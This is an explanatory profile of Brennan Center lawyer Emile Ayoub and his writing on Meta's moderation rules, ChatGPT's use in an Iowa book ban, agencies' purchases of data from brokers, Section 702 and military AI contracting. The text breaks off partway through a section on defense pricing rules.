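# Emile Ayoub: legal career and work on government surveillance and military AI

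## Who is Emile Ayoub, and how did he come to write about AI?

Emile Ayoub is a lawyer in the Liberty and National Security Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. He writes, usually with a co-author, about government surveillance, the personal data that agencies buy, and the military's use of artificial intelligence (AI). The oldest piece on his author page at Just Security, an online forum on national security, foreign policy and rights, is from March 2023 and covers Meta's rules for politicians on Facebook and Instagram. By that October he had turned to AI, writing about an Iowa school district that had asked ChatGPT which library books to remove.

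### Education and career

According to his Just Security author page, *Emile Ayoub*, Ayoub earned a BA from the University of California, Los Angeles, and a law degree (JD), magna cum laude, from the University of California, Irvine. Before joining the Brennan Center, he was a digital rights consultant and lecturer in the International Justice Clinic at Irvine's law school, clerked for Judge Roslynn R. Mauskopf of the federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York, and worked as a litigation associate at the law firm Milbank. The biography gives no dates for these jobs and doesn't make clear whether he worked at the clinic before or after his clerkship.

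Ayoub was working at the Brennan Center by October 2023, when the host of the Just Security podcast episode *The Dangers of Using AI to Ban Books* introduced him as counsel there. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, a July 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls him senior counsel.

### The program and his co-authors

In Toh and Ayoub's report on military contracting, *The Business of Military AI* (2026), the Brennan Center describes its purpose as reforming and, when necessary, defending the country's systems of democracy and justice. Much of its work concerns voting rights, campaign finance and mass incarceration. Its Liberty and National Security Program handles security issues, and its stated aim is effective national security policy that respects constitutional values and the rule of law, according to Just Security's biography *Elizabeth Goitein*. The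 Center does advocacy as well as research, so most of what Ayoub publishes argues for a change in law or policy.

Three colleagues have written with him. Faiza Patel, a senior director of the program, co-wrote both of his 2023 articles. Her Brennan Center biography, *Faiza Patel*, lists reports going back to 2011 on social media monitoring, the surveillance of minority communities and the "Muslim ban". She also sits on Just Security's board of editors. Elizabeth Goitein, also a senior director, has written with Ayoub about agencies' purchases of data. She was counsel to Senator Russ Feingold, handling government secrecy and privacy. Amos Toh, a senior counsel and manager in the program, has written with Ayoub about the military. Toh came from Human Rights Watch, where he was the senior researcher on AI and human rights, according to the Brennan Center's *Amos Toh*.

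Ayoub's work on surveillance often concerns the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars unreasonable searches. In *DHS is Circumventing Constitution by Buying Data*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Venkatesh and Yu (2026) explain that the amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches private information. A warrant is an order from a judge, who must first find good reason to think that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. An agency can avoid this review if it can buy the same information.

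*The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), from the Brennan Center, defines a foundation model roughly as an AI model that learns from massive datasets to do general tasks, such as composing text, altering images or generating audio. It gives Anthropic's model Claude as its example, and the models behind ChatGPT are also foundation models. A spam filter does one job that its makers built and tested it for, but ChatGPT can be used for tasks it wasn't specifically built to do, such as sorting library books.

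### Meta and the return of Donald Trump

After Donald Trump praised the rioters who stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Meta suspended him from Facebook and Instagram for two years. It reinstated him in early 2023, saying the risk to public safety had "sufficiently receded", and announced new safeguards against repeat offenses. In *Is Meta Up for the Challenge Now That It's Reinstated Trump?*, published in Just Security on March 14, 2023, Ayoub and Patel asked whether the safeguards would change anything.

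Much of the article collects Meta's main rules, which the company had scattered over separate blog posts. The Community Standards apply to everybody, yet by Meta's count Trump had broken them only once, when he mocked the weight of a man at a rally. A system called cross-check took posts by high-reach users out of ordinary moderation and sent them to a team of senior officials, and violating posts took more than five days on average to come down. Under its exemption for "newsworthy" posts, Meta had once presumed that whatever a public figure says is of public interest, but it now weighed that interest against the risk of harm. A June 2021 rule allowed the company to restrict a public figure for up to two years for inciting or celebrating civil unrest. Under the newest rule, Meta could penalize a reinstated figure for posts that broke none of its standards, if they added to the kind of risk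 that had led to the suspension.

The paper then applies these rules to a hypothetical case in which Trump, campaigning in 2024, posts doubts about the fairness of the coming election. Even if the post is within the Community Standards, Meta could limit its reach, then cut off his advertising tools, then disable the account, or it could do none of this. Each step depends on how the company weighs the risk, and the paper's main finding is that Meta had "just as much discretion as ever". The paper credits the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, with forcing some of the process into the open, since cross-check was not public knowledge until the Board reviewed the Trump case. It also points out that a power to act on "civil unrest" would have been useful against the military officials in Myanmar who incited violence against the Rohingya, but that Meta might equally have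 used it against the leaders of the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd.

Ayoub and Patel do not offer a better rule. They concede that Meta needs rules clear enough to follow and flexible enough to meet unforeseen threats, and that such rules are hard to write. The article hardly mentions AI. The next one drew on experience of content moderation, including the Oversight Board's decisions, and on a suspicion of loose standards applied by people who rarely have to explain themselves.

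### ChatGPT and the Iowa book ban

On May 26, 2023, Iowa Governor Kim Reynolds signed Senate File 496. The law requires public school libraries, from kindergarten through twelfth grade, to stock only "age appropriate" books and bans any with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". It also restricts teaching about gender identity and sexual orientation through sixth grade. Schools had about three months to comply.

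The Mason City Community School District used ChatGPT as a shortcut for deciding which library books to remove, according to Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books*. Administrators compiled a list of commonly challenged books and took out those that people had challenged for reasons other than sex. For each remaining title in the district's libraries, they asked ChatGPT whether the book described or depicted a sex act, in wording close to the law's. If the answer was yes, they put the book into storage. The district checked 50 books with ChatGPT, according to the *AI Harm Report* (2023) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. It removed 19, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. As the district reported it, the question named a book but did not include its text, so the answer depended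 on what the model had learned about that book in training.

Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent in charge, was unenthusiastic about the law. She told Popular Science that her staff had more important things to do than work out how to protect children from books, but that they had a duty to comply and wanted "a defensible process". In a statement carried by Fortune (2023), she said reading every book was "simply not feasible". She thought the law's age-appropriateness test was "pretty subjective" and the question about sex acts "more objective", so she asked ChatGPT only about sex acts. She had taught English and could check some answers against books she knew. The district's teacher librarian also reviewed the final list of 19 and found nothing surprising.

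Ayoub and Patel replied on October 3, 2023, with *Using AI to Comply With Book Bans Makes Those Laws More Dangerous*, in Just Security. They oppose the bans as a threat to students' access to information and to speech about sexuality, teen pregnancy and sexual health. Their separate argument about AI starts from social media companies' experience with automated moderation. Software has mostly succeeded at catching child sexual abuse material. It gives each known image a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares new uploads with a database of those fingerprints. Ayoub explained on the podcast that this works because platforms remove such images whatever the context, so the software doesn't have to judge it.

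Other sexual content is different because it has to be judged in context. One of the Oversight Board's first cases involved a post showing breast cancer symptoms on uncovered breasts. Meta's policy allowed such pictures for medical purposes, but its classifier removed the post. In one study, AI tools were more likely to label photographs of women "sexually suggestive", especially if they showed pregnant bellies or exercise, and flagged National Cancer Institute images on how to do a clinical breast exam. A law that requires someone to decide whether a book is suitable for children calls for much the same judgment.

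Generative AI, they argue, has further faults. It makes up plausible falsehoods, gives different answers to similar questions, and responds to small changes in wording, so whoever writes the prompt can change which books it flags, deliberately or not. They also worry about scale. A new Texas law required nearly 300 vendors to rate every book they sold to schools for sexual content, including titles already sold. If a tool got 1 percent of the titles wrong, hundreds of books could disappear from circulation. (This assumes a combined list of at least 20,000 titles, which is plausible for 300 vendors.) Officials, they add, could use the tool's answer to "escape accountability" for their own choices.

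On the podcast later that month, Ayoub added that schools have an incentive to remove too many books, because they risk nothing by doing so but face penalties, including the loss of teachers' licenses, if they break these laws. He gave the example of Urbandale, Iowa, where administrators first sought to remove 374 books, including *Catch-22* and *The Catcher in the Rye*, and cut the list to 64 after public pressure.

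The Urbandale figures are some evidence against the claim that AI makes the bans worse. Fear of penalties had produced a list there far longer than Mason City's 19 books. The comparison is loose, since Mason City began with a short list of books that people had already challenged, but it suggests that the law's incentives mattered more than the tool.

The evidence of error is also weaker than the article suggests. Ayoub and Patel write that ChatGPT wrongly flagged three books. On the podcast, Ayoub named them as *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian*, *Friday Night Lights* and *The Kite Runner*, and said none of them depicts a sex act. But the rape of a boy is central to the plot of *The Kite Runner*. When Popular Science asked ChatGPT about that novel twice, the first answer was that it had little or no explicit sexual content, and the second was that it contained a description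 of a sexual assault. This is good evidence that ChatGPT is inconsistent, but not that the answer the district originally received was wrong.

Ayoub and Patel also say that journalists who tried to replicate the district's prompts got different results. Popular Science, at least, asked a different question, whether the books contained "explicit or sexual scenes", and ChatGPT put only four of the 19 in its explicit category. The result supports Ayoub and Patel's point about how much the wording matters, but it does not show that the same question gets different answers. The studies of bias mostly tested software that classifies photographs, and a language model answering questions about novels may fail in other ways. Ayoub and Patel are more careful here and say only that "early analyses" point in the same direction.

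They take the correction of the three titles as proof that people must check what AI tools produce. This is less comforting than it sounds, because Exman and the librarian had both checked the list before it became public, and *Friday Night Lights* came off it only after its author, Buzz Bissinger, objected in the press. A reviewer who sees a finished list and has no time to read the books will probably let most of it through.

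The point about accountability holds up better. Exman chose ChatGPT partly because she thought it was objective, and "defensible" was her own word for what she wanted. But she told reporters which software she had used and how, and without that, critics would have had little to criticize. The worry applies more to officials who don't disclose that they use such tools.

Others have since deliberately automated the search for objectionable books. 404 Media has described a scanner called BLOCKADE, which uses models from xAI or OpenAI to assess a book and builds a "risk profile" that the user can export as a PDF. BLOCKADE seems to be for people who want books removed, whereas Mason City's officials wanted to finish a chore.

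The Iowa law has gone in and out of force. Judge Stephen Locher, a federal trial judge, blocked parts of it in December 2023, and the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted his order the following August, according to the ABA Journal's *8th Circuit allows Iowa book ban to take effect*. He blocked the book provision again in March 2025. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that, of the books he studied, he found Iowa had legal grounds to remove only Maia Kobabe's illustrated memoir *Gender Queer*. In May 2025 he also blocked part of the restriction on gender identity and sexual orientation. On April 6, 2026, a three-judge appeals panel threw out both 2025 orders, and the law is in effect while the cases continue in the lower court, according to AP (2026).

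The panel reasoned that the books in a school library can count as part of the curriculum, over which the state has wide control. It added that students have no First Amendment right to books of their choosing "at taxpayer expense", a passage also quoted in the Iowa magazine Little Village. The state's attorney general, Brenna Bird, called the outcome a victory for parental rights and local control in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Celebrates Win for Iowa Parents after Court Decisions* (2026). A lawyer for the challengers told AP that it was "not the end of the fight". School librarians were still protesting on May 27, in the American Association of School Librarians' *AASL Issues Statement on Injunction of Senate File 496* (2026). Districts again face the pressure that led Mason City to use ChatGPT, but the court dispute is about what the law forbids and does not appear to have addressed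 how a district draws up its list.

### Where he publishes, and his work since 2023

Ayoub's author page at Just Security lists the two articles with Patel, the podcast, and a May 24, 2024 assessment of the intelligence agencies' policy on data that anyone can buy. The Brennan Center published his longest work, the March 2026 report with Toh on how the military buys AI. Patel has continued to write about related subjects alone, arguing in Just Security in July 2026 that the Pentagon could use commercial language models on Americans (*AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*) and that using them in foreign intelligence surveillance erodes the rules protecting Americans' civil liberties (*AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*).

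That same month Ayoub spoke to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists for its article on Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. He said industry had become influential in national security policy, with leading AI companies "framing too much regulation as a national ...". According to the Bulletin, nine AI companies with Pentagon business raised their defense lobbying spending from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade, still far below what the largest traditional contractors spend.

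A change in purchasing rules comes closer to proving influence than money spent on lobbying does. Technology firms had long urged the Pentagon to make more use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from standard contracting regulations, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, had pressed for such changes. He argues that the United States cannot keep its military lead over China while it buys technology so slowly.

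## Why does he want to stop agencies from buying personal data?

Ayoub argues that a government agency shouldn't be able to buy information about Americans if it would otherwise need a warrant, court order or subpoena to get it. A gap in US law called the data broker loophole now allows this. Data brokers are companies that collect personal data from apps, advertisers and other sources and sell it. In *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, which the Brennan Center published in February 2024, Ayoub and Goitein argued for closing the gap. The Brennan Center's two-page brief from March 2026, *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole*, lists them as contacts but not as authors.

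### One record's path from an app to an agency

Suppose someone installs a Muslim prayer app that uses the phone's location to work out prayer times and the direction of Mecca. The app records the device's identifier, its coordinates and the time. The United States has no comprehensive data privacy law and relies on notice and consent, according to the Brennan Center's *Strengthening the American Privacy Rights Act*, another brief with the same two contacts. Once the user accepts the terms, the developer can generally sell the record to a broker.

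The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 prohibits phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to government agencies. It doesn't stop them from selling to brokers, and it doesn't cover the brokers themselves, which barely existed when Congress passed it. So a company that may not sell its customers' records to the FBI can sell them to a broker, and the broker can sell them to the FBI. In the 2024 Brennan Center paper, Ayoub and Goitein describe such data as "laundered through a middleman". (The developer of a prayer app may not count as a phone or internet company under the 1986 law at all, in which case the agency wouldn't even need the middleman.)

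The broker's sale of data to an agency raises the question of whether the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records from cell towers, because they reveal so much about a person's life. Government lawyers read the ruling narrowly. In *Assessing the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*, published by Just Security in May 2024, Ayoub writes that agencies apply it only to cell-tower records, and only when the government compels a company to disclose them. Agencies see no need for a warrant when a broker is willing to sell. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, according to a 2020 Motherboard report that Patel cites.

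The Court has since rejected part of the agencies' reading. In *Chatrie v. United States*, in June 2026, it extended *Carpenter* beyond cell-tower records to even a short stretch of location history. But *Chatrie* also involved compulsion, since Google had to give the police the data, and courts have still not squarely decided whether buying location data is equivalent to compelling its disclosure, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026). The Brennan Center's brief goes further than the courts have when it calls the data agencies buy "Fourth Amendment-protected". Ayoub was more careful under his own name, writing that the purchases violate "the spirit of the Court's ruling, if not its letter".

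### What agencies buy and how they combine it

In the March 2026 brief, the Brennan Center lists the reported buyers of location data as the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Defense Department, the Internal Revenue Service and three parts of the Department of Homeland Security: Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service. ICE recently bought access to the location records of hundreds of millions of people. The National Security Agency has bought data on Americans' internet activity, including metadata (who contacted whom, and when) for communications that never left the country.

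Much of this list rests on press reports, but officials have confirmed some of it. The Homeland Security inspector general found that all three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data without following its privacy policies or completing legally required privacy assessments. The IRS confirmed to members of Congress that it had used products from the broker Venntel, according to *Federal Acquisition of Commercially Available Information* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The total amount of data bought is unknown. A 2022 report by advisers to the Director of National Intelligence, declassified in 2023, found that even the intelligence agencies did not know how much data they were buying or what they were doing with it, according to Baumohl (2023) in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*.

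One location record reveals little, but thousands from the same device show where it is at night, which is probably the owner's home, and where it is during the working day. Someone with that data can then use public records to find the owner's name. In 2019, New York Times journalists obtained supposedly anonymous location data on more than 12 million Americans and used public records to identify Secret Service agents guarding President Trump, as a former FBI agent recalled in a Brennan Center letter to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

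Agencies have long had software for this kind of matching. Patel describes FALCON-SA, a Palantir tool that ICE has used to link government and commercial databases. Such tools typically join records from different datasets when they share an identifier, such as a name or phone number. Large language models can also work with text that hasn't been sorted into fields, and can guess who wrote it from its content and style. In studies that Patel cites, models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and re-identified some participants in a set of interviews with the identifying details redacted. An analyst could also start from a trait instead of a name, and ask which people in a dataset are likely to join a protest against ICE.

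The Center claims in the brief that AI lets agencies assemble a comprehensive picture of people's lives on a "previously unimaginable scale". The studies make this plausible, but they are evidence only of what models can do. The Center's only evidence on how agencies actually use them is a press report that the Pentagon was demanding the ability to run AI on Americans' browsing and location records, a point in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Language models probably also help more with posts and messages than with coordinates, which older software already handles well. Patel also cites a study that found five models overestimated the chance of their answers being right by 20 to 60 percent, which matters if a wrong match puts someone on a watchlist.

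### The intelligence agencies' own rules

On May 8, 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. "Commercially available information" is the agencies' term for data that anyone, including the government, can buy. Avril Haines, then the director, said the framework "provides effective governance", according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases IC CAI policy framework*. Ayoub's critique followed later that month, and the Brennan Center published a version of it in September.

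The framework has nine general principles for all such data and stricter rules for sensitive data. A purchase is sensitive if the agency expects it to contain a "substantial volume" of personally identifiable information about Americans. It is also sensitive if it contains more than a minimal volume of data on matters such as race, religion, health or finances, or on activities that establish a "pattern of life". Before acquiring sensitive data, the agency must assess the privacy risks, make a reasonable effort to trace the original source, and decide whether the data's value likely outweighs the risks. The agency's head or a senior delegate must approve. The agency must then adopt at least one extra safeguard, keep records, and report to ODNI every year. ODNI must report to the public every two years.

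Ayoub thinks the framework's record-keeping and reporting could be a real improvement, but he objects that the rest leaves nearly everything to the agencies. Nobody has defined a "substantial volume". Agencies choose their safeguards from a list of examples, can depart from the procedures in an emergency, and can leave privacy officials out of a purchase decision for operational security. Above all, the framework doesn't ban the purchase of any kind of data.

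Some of his detailed criticisms are a little harsh. As he says, the main list in the definition of sensitive data doesn't explicitly include location, but in the definitions at the end ODNI gives a phone's location "over an extended period of time" as an example of personally identifiable information, so a substantial volume of it would count. It is less clear whether location data from short periods, which the Supreme Court protected in *Chatrie* two years later, would count. An agency that invokes an emergency must document its reasons and promptly complete the steps it skipped. It also can't bypass its lawyers entirely, since its assigned counsel must determine whether it has authority to acquire the data.

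Ayoub's main objection still holds despite all this. For some kinds of data, Congress and the courts have already weighed privacy against the government's needs and decided that the government must use legal process. Ayoub argues that an agency shouldn't substitute "its own balancing test" for theirs. ODNI would reply that no court has required legal process for a purchase. But if a warrant is required because of how much the data reveal, the same reason applies to purchased data, which reveal just as much.

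Later in 2024, ODNI replaced the framework with a memorandum, policy 504 (01), that keeps nearly the same rules. The rules stayed in place after the change of administration, and in May 2026 the U.S. Space Force issued its *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* to comply with them. A future director could still withdraw the rules without asking Congress, which is one reason to prefer a statute.

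### The bills

In 2024, Ayoub and Goitein recommended the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. It would prohibit law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying Americans' location data, communications data that the 1986 law protects, and data that a seller obtained through illegitimate scraping (automated copying from websites). It makes exceptions for emergencies, and agencies could still get the data with a warrant, court order or subpoena. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. The bill would not cover health, financial or biometric data, as the Brennan Center acknowledges.

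The Government Surveillance Reform Act would cover more kinds of data. An agency buying a large dataset may be unable to tell which records belong to Americans, and Ayoub explains in Just Security that the bill would let the agency buy such a dataset if it followed strict rules on handling the Americans' records. POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole* lists two other bills in the current Congress that address the loophole: the Security and Freedom Enhancement Act (S. 3893) and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act. Supporters will have to reintroduce any of these bills that have not passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027.

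### Objections to a ban

In the March 2026 brief, the Center answers three arguments against these bills. One is that the government should be able to buy whatever private companies can, which is close to the agencies' official position. According to Reason's *Intelligence Services Evade 4th Amendment by Paying for Your Data*, the advisers' 2022 report explains that the agencies treat such data as publicly available because they are "openly for sale to the general public". The Center replies that private buyers can't arrest, deport, tax or imprison anybody, and that the Fourth Amendment binds only the government.

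The point about coercive power is persuasive. The constitutional point is weaker, because the courts haven't decided whether a purchase evades the Fourth Amendment. Ayoub argues more convincingly in his Just Security article that ODNI, by writing special rules for purchases, has already accepted that the government should not be treated as just another customer. A ban on government purchases would still leave the data on sale to everyone else. The Center says Congress can also consider a consumer privacy law, and a House panel held a hearing on a Republican proposal in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Such a law won't necessarily close the loophole. The Center calculated that an earlier proposal, the American Privacy Rights Act, would have exempted nearly all government purchases, because it excluded companies that handle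 data on an agency's behalf.

Another objection is that China and other rivals could keep buying the data while US agencies could not. In the opening of its framework, ODNI lists "foreign adversaries" among the buyers and says that US agencies buy "like these other purchasers", but it doesn't argue that a ban would put the country at a disadvantage. The Center points to Justice Department rules that limit exports of sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries. It adds that China's disrespect for Americans' privacy is no reason for the US government to disrespect it too.

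The export rules are probably a weak answer. In the letter on data brokers, a Brennan Center fellow warned that foreign services can buy through "witting or unwitting cut-outs". Duke University researchers, using a .asia web domain and a Singaporean internet address, bought personal data on thousands of active-duty service members. Some brokers charged as little as 12 cents a person, according to The Record's *ODNI guidelines for handling commercially available data to be released ‘any day’*. The purchases predate the rules, so they don't show how well the rules work. But the objection is poor even if the rules fail. China's purchases are a reason to restrict what brokers sell, and US agencies don't protect Americans from those purchases by buying the same records.

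Lindsay Rodman, a Pentagon lawyer for intelligence matters, raised the public safety objection shortly before the 2024 House vote. She said that she and the intelligence agencies opposed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act because it could create "serious obstacles" to their work. She also said that few missions requiring data involve US citizens and that there was no "deep hunger" for it, The Record reported. If so, a ban would interfere with few missions. But she insisted that some do need the data, and agencies may want foreign records that come mixed with Americans' records.

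The Center replies that bulk buying is new, that officers used to get by with warrants, court orders and subpoenas, and that opponents have offered no evidence that ending the purchases would harm safety. This reply overlooks a real drawback. A warrant requires grounds in advance, whereas an agency with a bulk database can look for people it doesn't yet suspect. Critics of the practice consider such searches the danger, but an investigator could reasonably regret losing them. The lack of evidence is also hard to interpret when the agencies keep most of their purchases secret. Still, only the agencies could produce examples, and The Record's account of Rodman's warning includes none.

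### Section 702 and the chance of a vote

Ayoub and Goitein wanted Congress to attach the ban to a renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a court order for each target, including their messages with Americans. It has little to do with data brokers, but it expires periodically, so its supporters need votes to renew it and reformers can ask for other changes in return. In 2024 Congress extended Section 702 without the ban.

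The next deadline came in 2026. In late April the House passed a renewal that Representative Ilhan Omar said had "no meaningful reforms", as Corbett (2026) reported in *42 House Democrats Join GOP in Passing Warrantless Mass Surveillance Bill*. The bill did not become law. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead ODNI temporarily. On June 11 the House failed to pass an extension, and Section 702 expired the next day.

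Collection under Section 702 has continued because the law keeps existing court authorizations in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court approved the latest authorizations on March 17, 2026, for a year. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate order for each target and probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 information, according to Michigan Public (2026).

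Supporters hope to renew Section 702 before Democrats take over both houses in January. Republican Senator Mike Rounds has described a plan to put the renewal in the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before then, warning that "a very different 702" would emerge next year, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. On November 12, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defense bill, require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages and close the data broker loophole, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from anoni.net. As of December 4, Congress had not restored it.

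Waiting until next year would probably help the reformers, but most of the debate is about requiring a warrant for searches, which would not restrict data purchases. *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, contends that the threat from Section 702 is now "dwarfed by the avalanche of commercially available data". Agencies can keep buying that data whether or not Section 702 is restored.

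## What did he and Amos Toh find about how the military buys AI?

In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub argue that the Pentagon is buying AI from a small group of technology companies under rules that increasingly let sellers keep their costs private. They also argue that these companies have pushed for looser rules.

Ayoub and Toh used federal procurement data, other public records, and interviews with AI and defense experts. This evidence has large gaps. The military's intelligence agencies can classify what they spend on AI, and the public contract databases leave out classified contracts. When the government buys through a reseller, the record may not name the company that made the product. The Pentagon also deleted its entries for a data-sharing contract worth up to $484 million, so Ayoub and Toh had to rely on a copy that the research group Tech Inquiry had saved.

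### What the $75 billion includes

Toh and Ayoub estimate that the cost of AI-related programs for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis "could surpass $75 billion". They don't show how they reached the total, but the five programs they describe alongside it add up to exactly $75 billion.

| Program | Amount | What the amount is | Known spending or commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
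| Golden Dome missile shield | $25 billion | Money Congress has appropriated | Not given |
| Army augmented reality headset | $22 billion | Contract ceiling | About $1.5 billion by 2023 |
| Army software from Palantir | $10 billion | Contract ceiling over 10 years | $71 million |
| Air Force drones that fly with crewed jets | $9 billion | Spending plan to 2029 | Not given |
| Cloud computing from four companies | $9 billion | Contract ceiling | About $1 billion by 2024 |

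The government may spend up to a contract's ceiling but doesn't have to. The three ceilings total $41 billion, but the known spending and commitments under them total about $2.6 billion, or 6 percent. The comparison is rough because the figures have different dates and the Palantir agreement was new. The Air Force figure is a forecast. Congress has provided the money for Golden Dome, but a missile shield also needs interceptors and sensors, so AI will account for only part of the cost.

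The $75 billion estimate also can't cover secret programs, and it excludes the intelligence agencies' separate cloud contracts, reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. The true cost could be higher or lower. The Pentagon's budget requests for AI, listed in the report's appendix, total only about $7.4 billion for fiscal years 2020 to 2025. That figure is probably too low, since the cost of AI inside a drone or a weapon can appear under another heading.

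Toh and Ayoub's "could surpass" is fair if the reader knows that a ceiling is the most that can be spent. The day after the report came out, the Brennan Center dropped this caution and wrote in an explainer that the Defense Department "has allocated at least some $75 billion" since 2016. The report doesn't support that claim, because unused ceilings and forecasts are not allocations.

A more recent count is smaller but easier to interpret. In July 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine notable AI firms had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year. Although $75 billion is a poor measure of the growth in federal AI contracts, Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* found that the growth was significant.

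### The Army headset

The headset program, called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, shows how far a ceiling can be from what the military spends and gets. The Army began developing it in 2018. The idea was to lay digital information over a soldier's view of the battlefield, with AI to detect and track objects of interest. In 2021 the Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion. (Toh and Ayoub give the date as 2018 in one place and 2021 in another, but the news report they cite is from March 2021.)

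The following year, the Defense Department's inspector general found that program officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset. In 2023, Representative Robert Wittman told a hearing that most soldiers who tried it had reported at least one physical impairment. Side effects included nausea, eye strain and neck strain. By then the program had cost about $1.5 billion. Anduril, a maker of AI-powered drones, took over as lead contractor in 2025. The Army still had no effective prototype when Toh and Ayoub published their report.

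Nearly 30 percent of the $75 billion is the spending ceiling for a product that didn't work, and the Army hasn't spent most of that amount. Still, $1.5 billion is a lot to pay to find out that a product doesn't work, and the Army could have learned some of this earlier by deciding in advance what would count as success. Someone who favors faster buying could take the outcome as good news, since the Army found the problem, changed contractors and kept most of the money.

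### Palantir and Anduril

Palantir, the data company, is the lead contractor for the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone footage, phone locations and other data. The system uses AI to help the military find and choose targets. Anduril, founded in 2017, started with surveillance towers on the border with Mexico and now supplies the military with drones, munitions and the software that connects them.

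Toh and Ayoub report that Palantir had $903 million in defense revenue in fiscal 2025 and Anduril had $912 million, a record for both. The two newcomers together had about 2 percent of the $76 billion that went to Lockheed Martin, the largest defense contractor, so the finding is about how fast they have grown.

Anduril's median annual growth between 2016 and 2025 was 143 percent, the highest among the 100 contractors with the most defense revenue in 2025. Palantir's was 54 percent, the fifth highest. Median annual growth can differ greatly from compound growth. Anduril's defense revenue rose from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025, about a 34-fold increase, which is a compound rate of 80 percent a year. If it had grown by 143 percent in each of those years, it would have reached about $5.6 billion.

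The median and compound growth rates can both be right because they measure different things. The median is the middle yearly growth rate, so a year in which revenue rose by a few million dollars counts as much as one in which it rose by hundreds of millions. It also includes the company's earliest years. Anduril first passed $10 million in 2019, so its growth that year was more than 170 percent. The compound rate starts after that jump and depends only on the first and last amounts. Palantir's figures differ in the same way. Its revenue grew from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, a compound rate of about 34 percent a year.

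A small starting base raises both measures. Anduril added $885 million in six years. If it had started from $100 million and added the same amount, its compound growth would have been about 46 percent a year instead of 80 percent. Lockheed could add that much by growing 1.2 percent in one year.

Toh and Ayoub partly deal with this by comparing each company with the 20 contractors whose defense revenue was closest to its own in the year it passed $10 million. Both companies far outgrew these peers. This is better evidence than the ranking of medians, which covers only companies that were large in 2025 and so leaves out any that grew quickly and then shrank. But they picked two companies already known for their success. Rapid growth also isn't confined to AI. The German weapons maker Diehl Defence had a median of 138 percent, and two construction companies, Tutor Perini and Nan, ranked just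 above Palantir.

Ayoub and Toh's worry about dependence is more about how the military uses the products. In 2025 the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion. Smaller suppliers such as Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Palantir for key components, and Anthropic supplied Claude to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. Ayoub and Toh fear that AI will end up "replacing one form of market concentration with another".

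The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is some evidence that a supplier can be hard to replace even when its share of the defense budget is tiny. The administration blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after the company refused to loosen limits on how the military could use its models. Eight months later, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. They cited press reports that the Pentagon was relying more on OpenAI but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

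### Three ways around the pricing rules

When only one company can supply a product, the government has little to compare its price with. For contracts above a certain size that lack adequate price competition, the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires the seller to hand over its cost and pricing data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If the data turn out to be wrong, the government can have the price adjusted.

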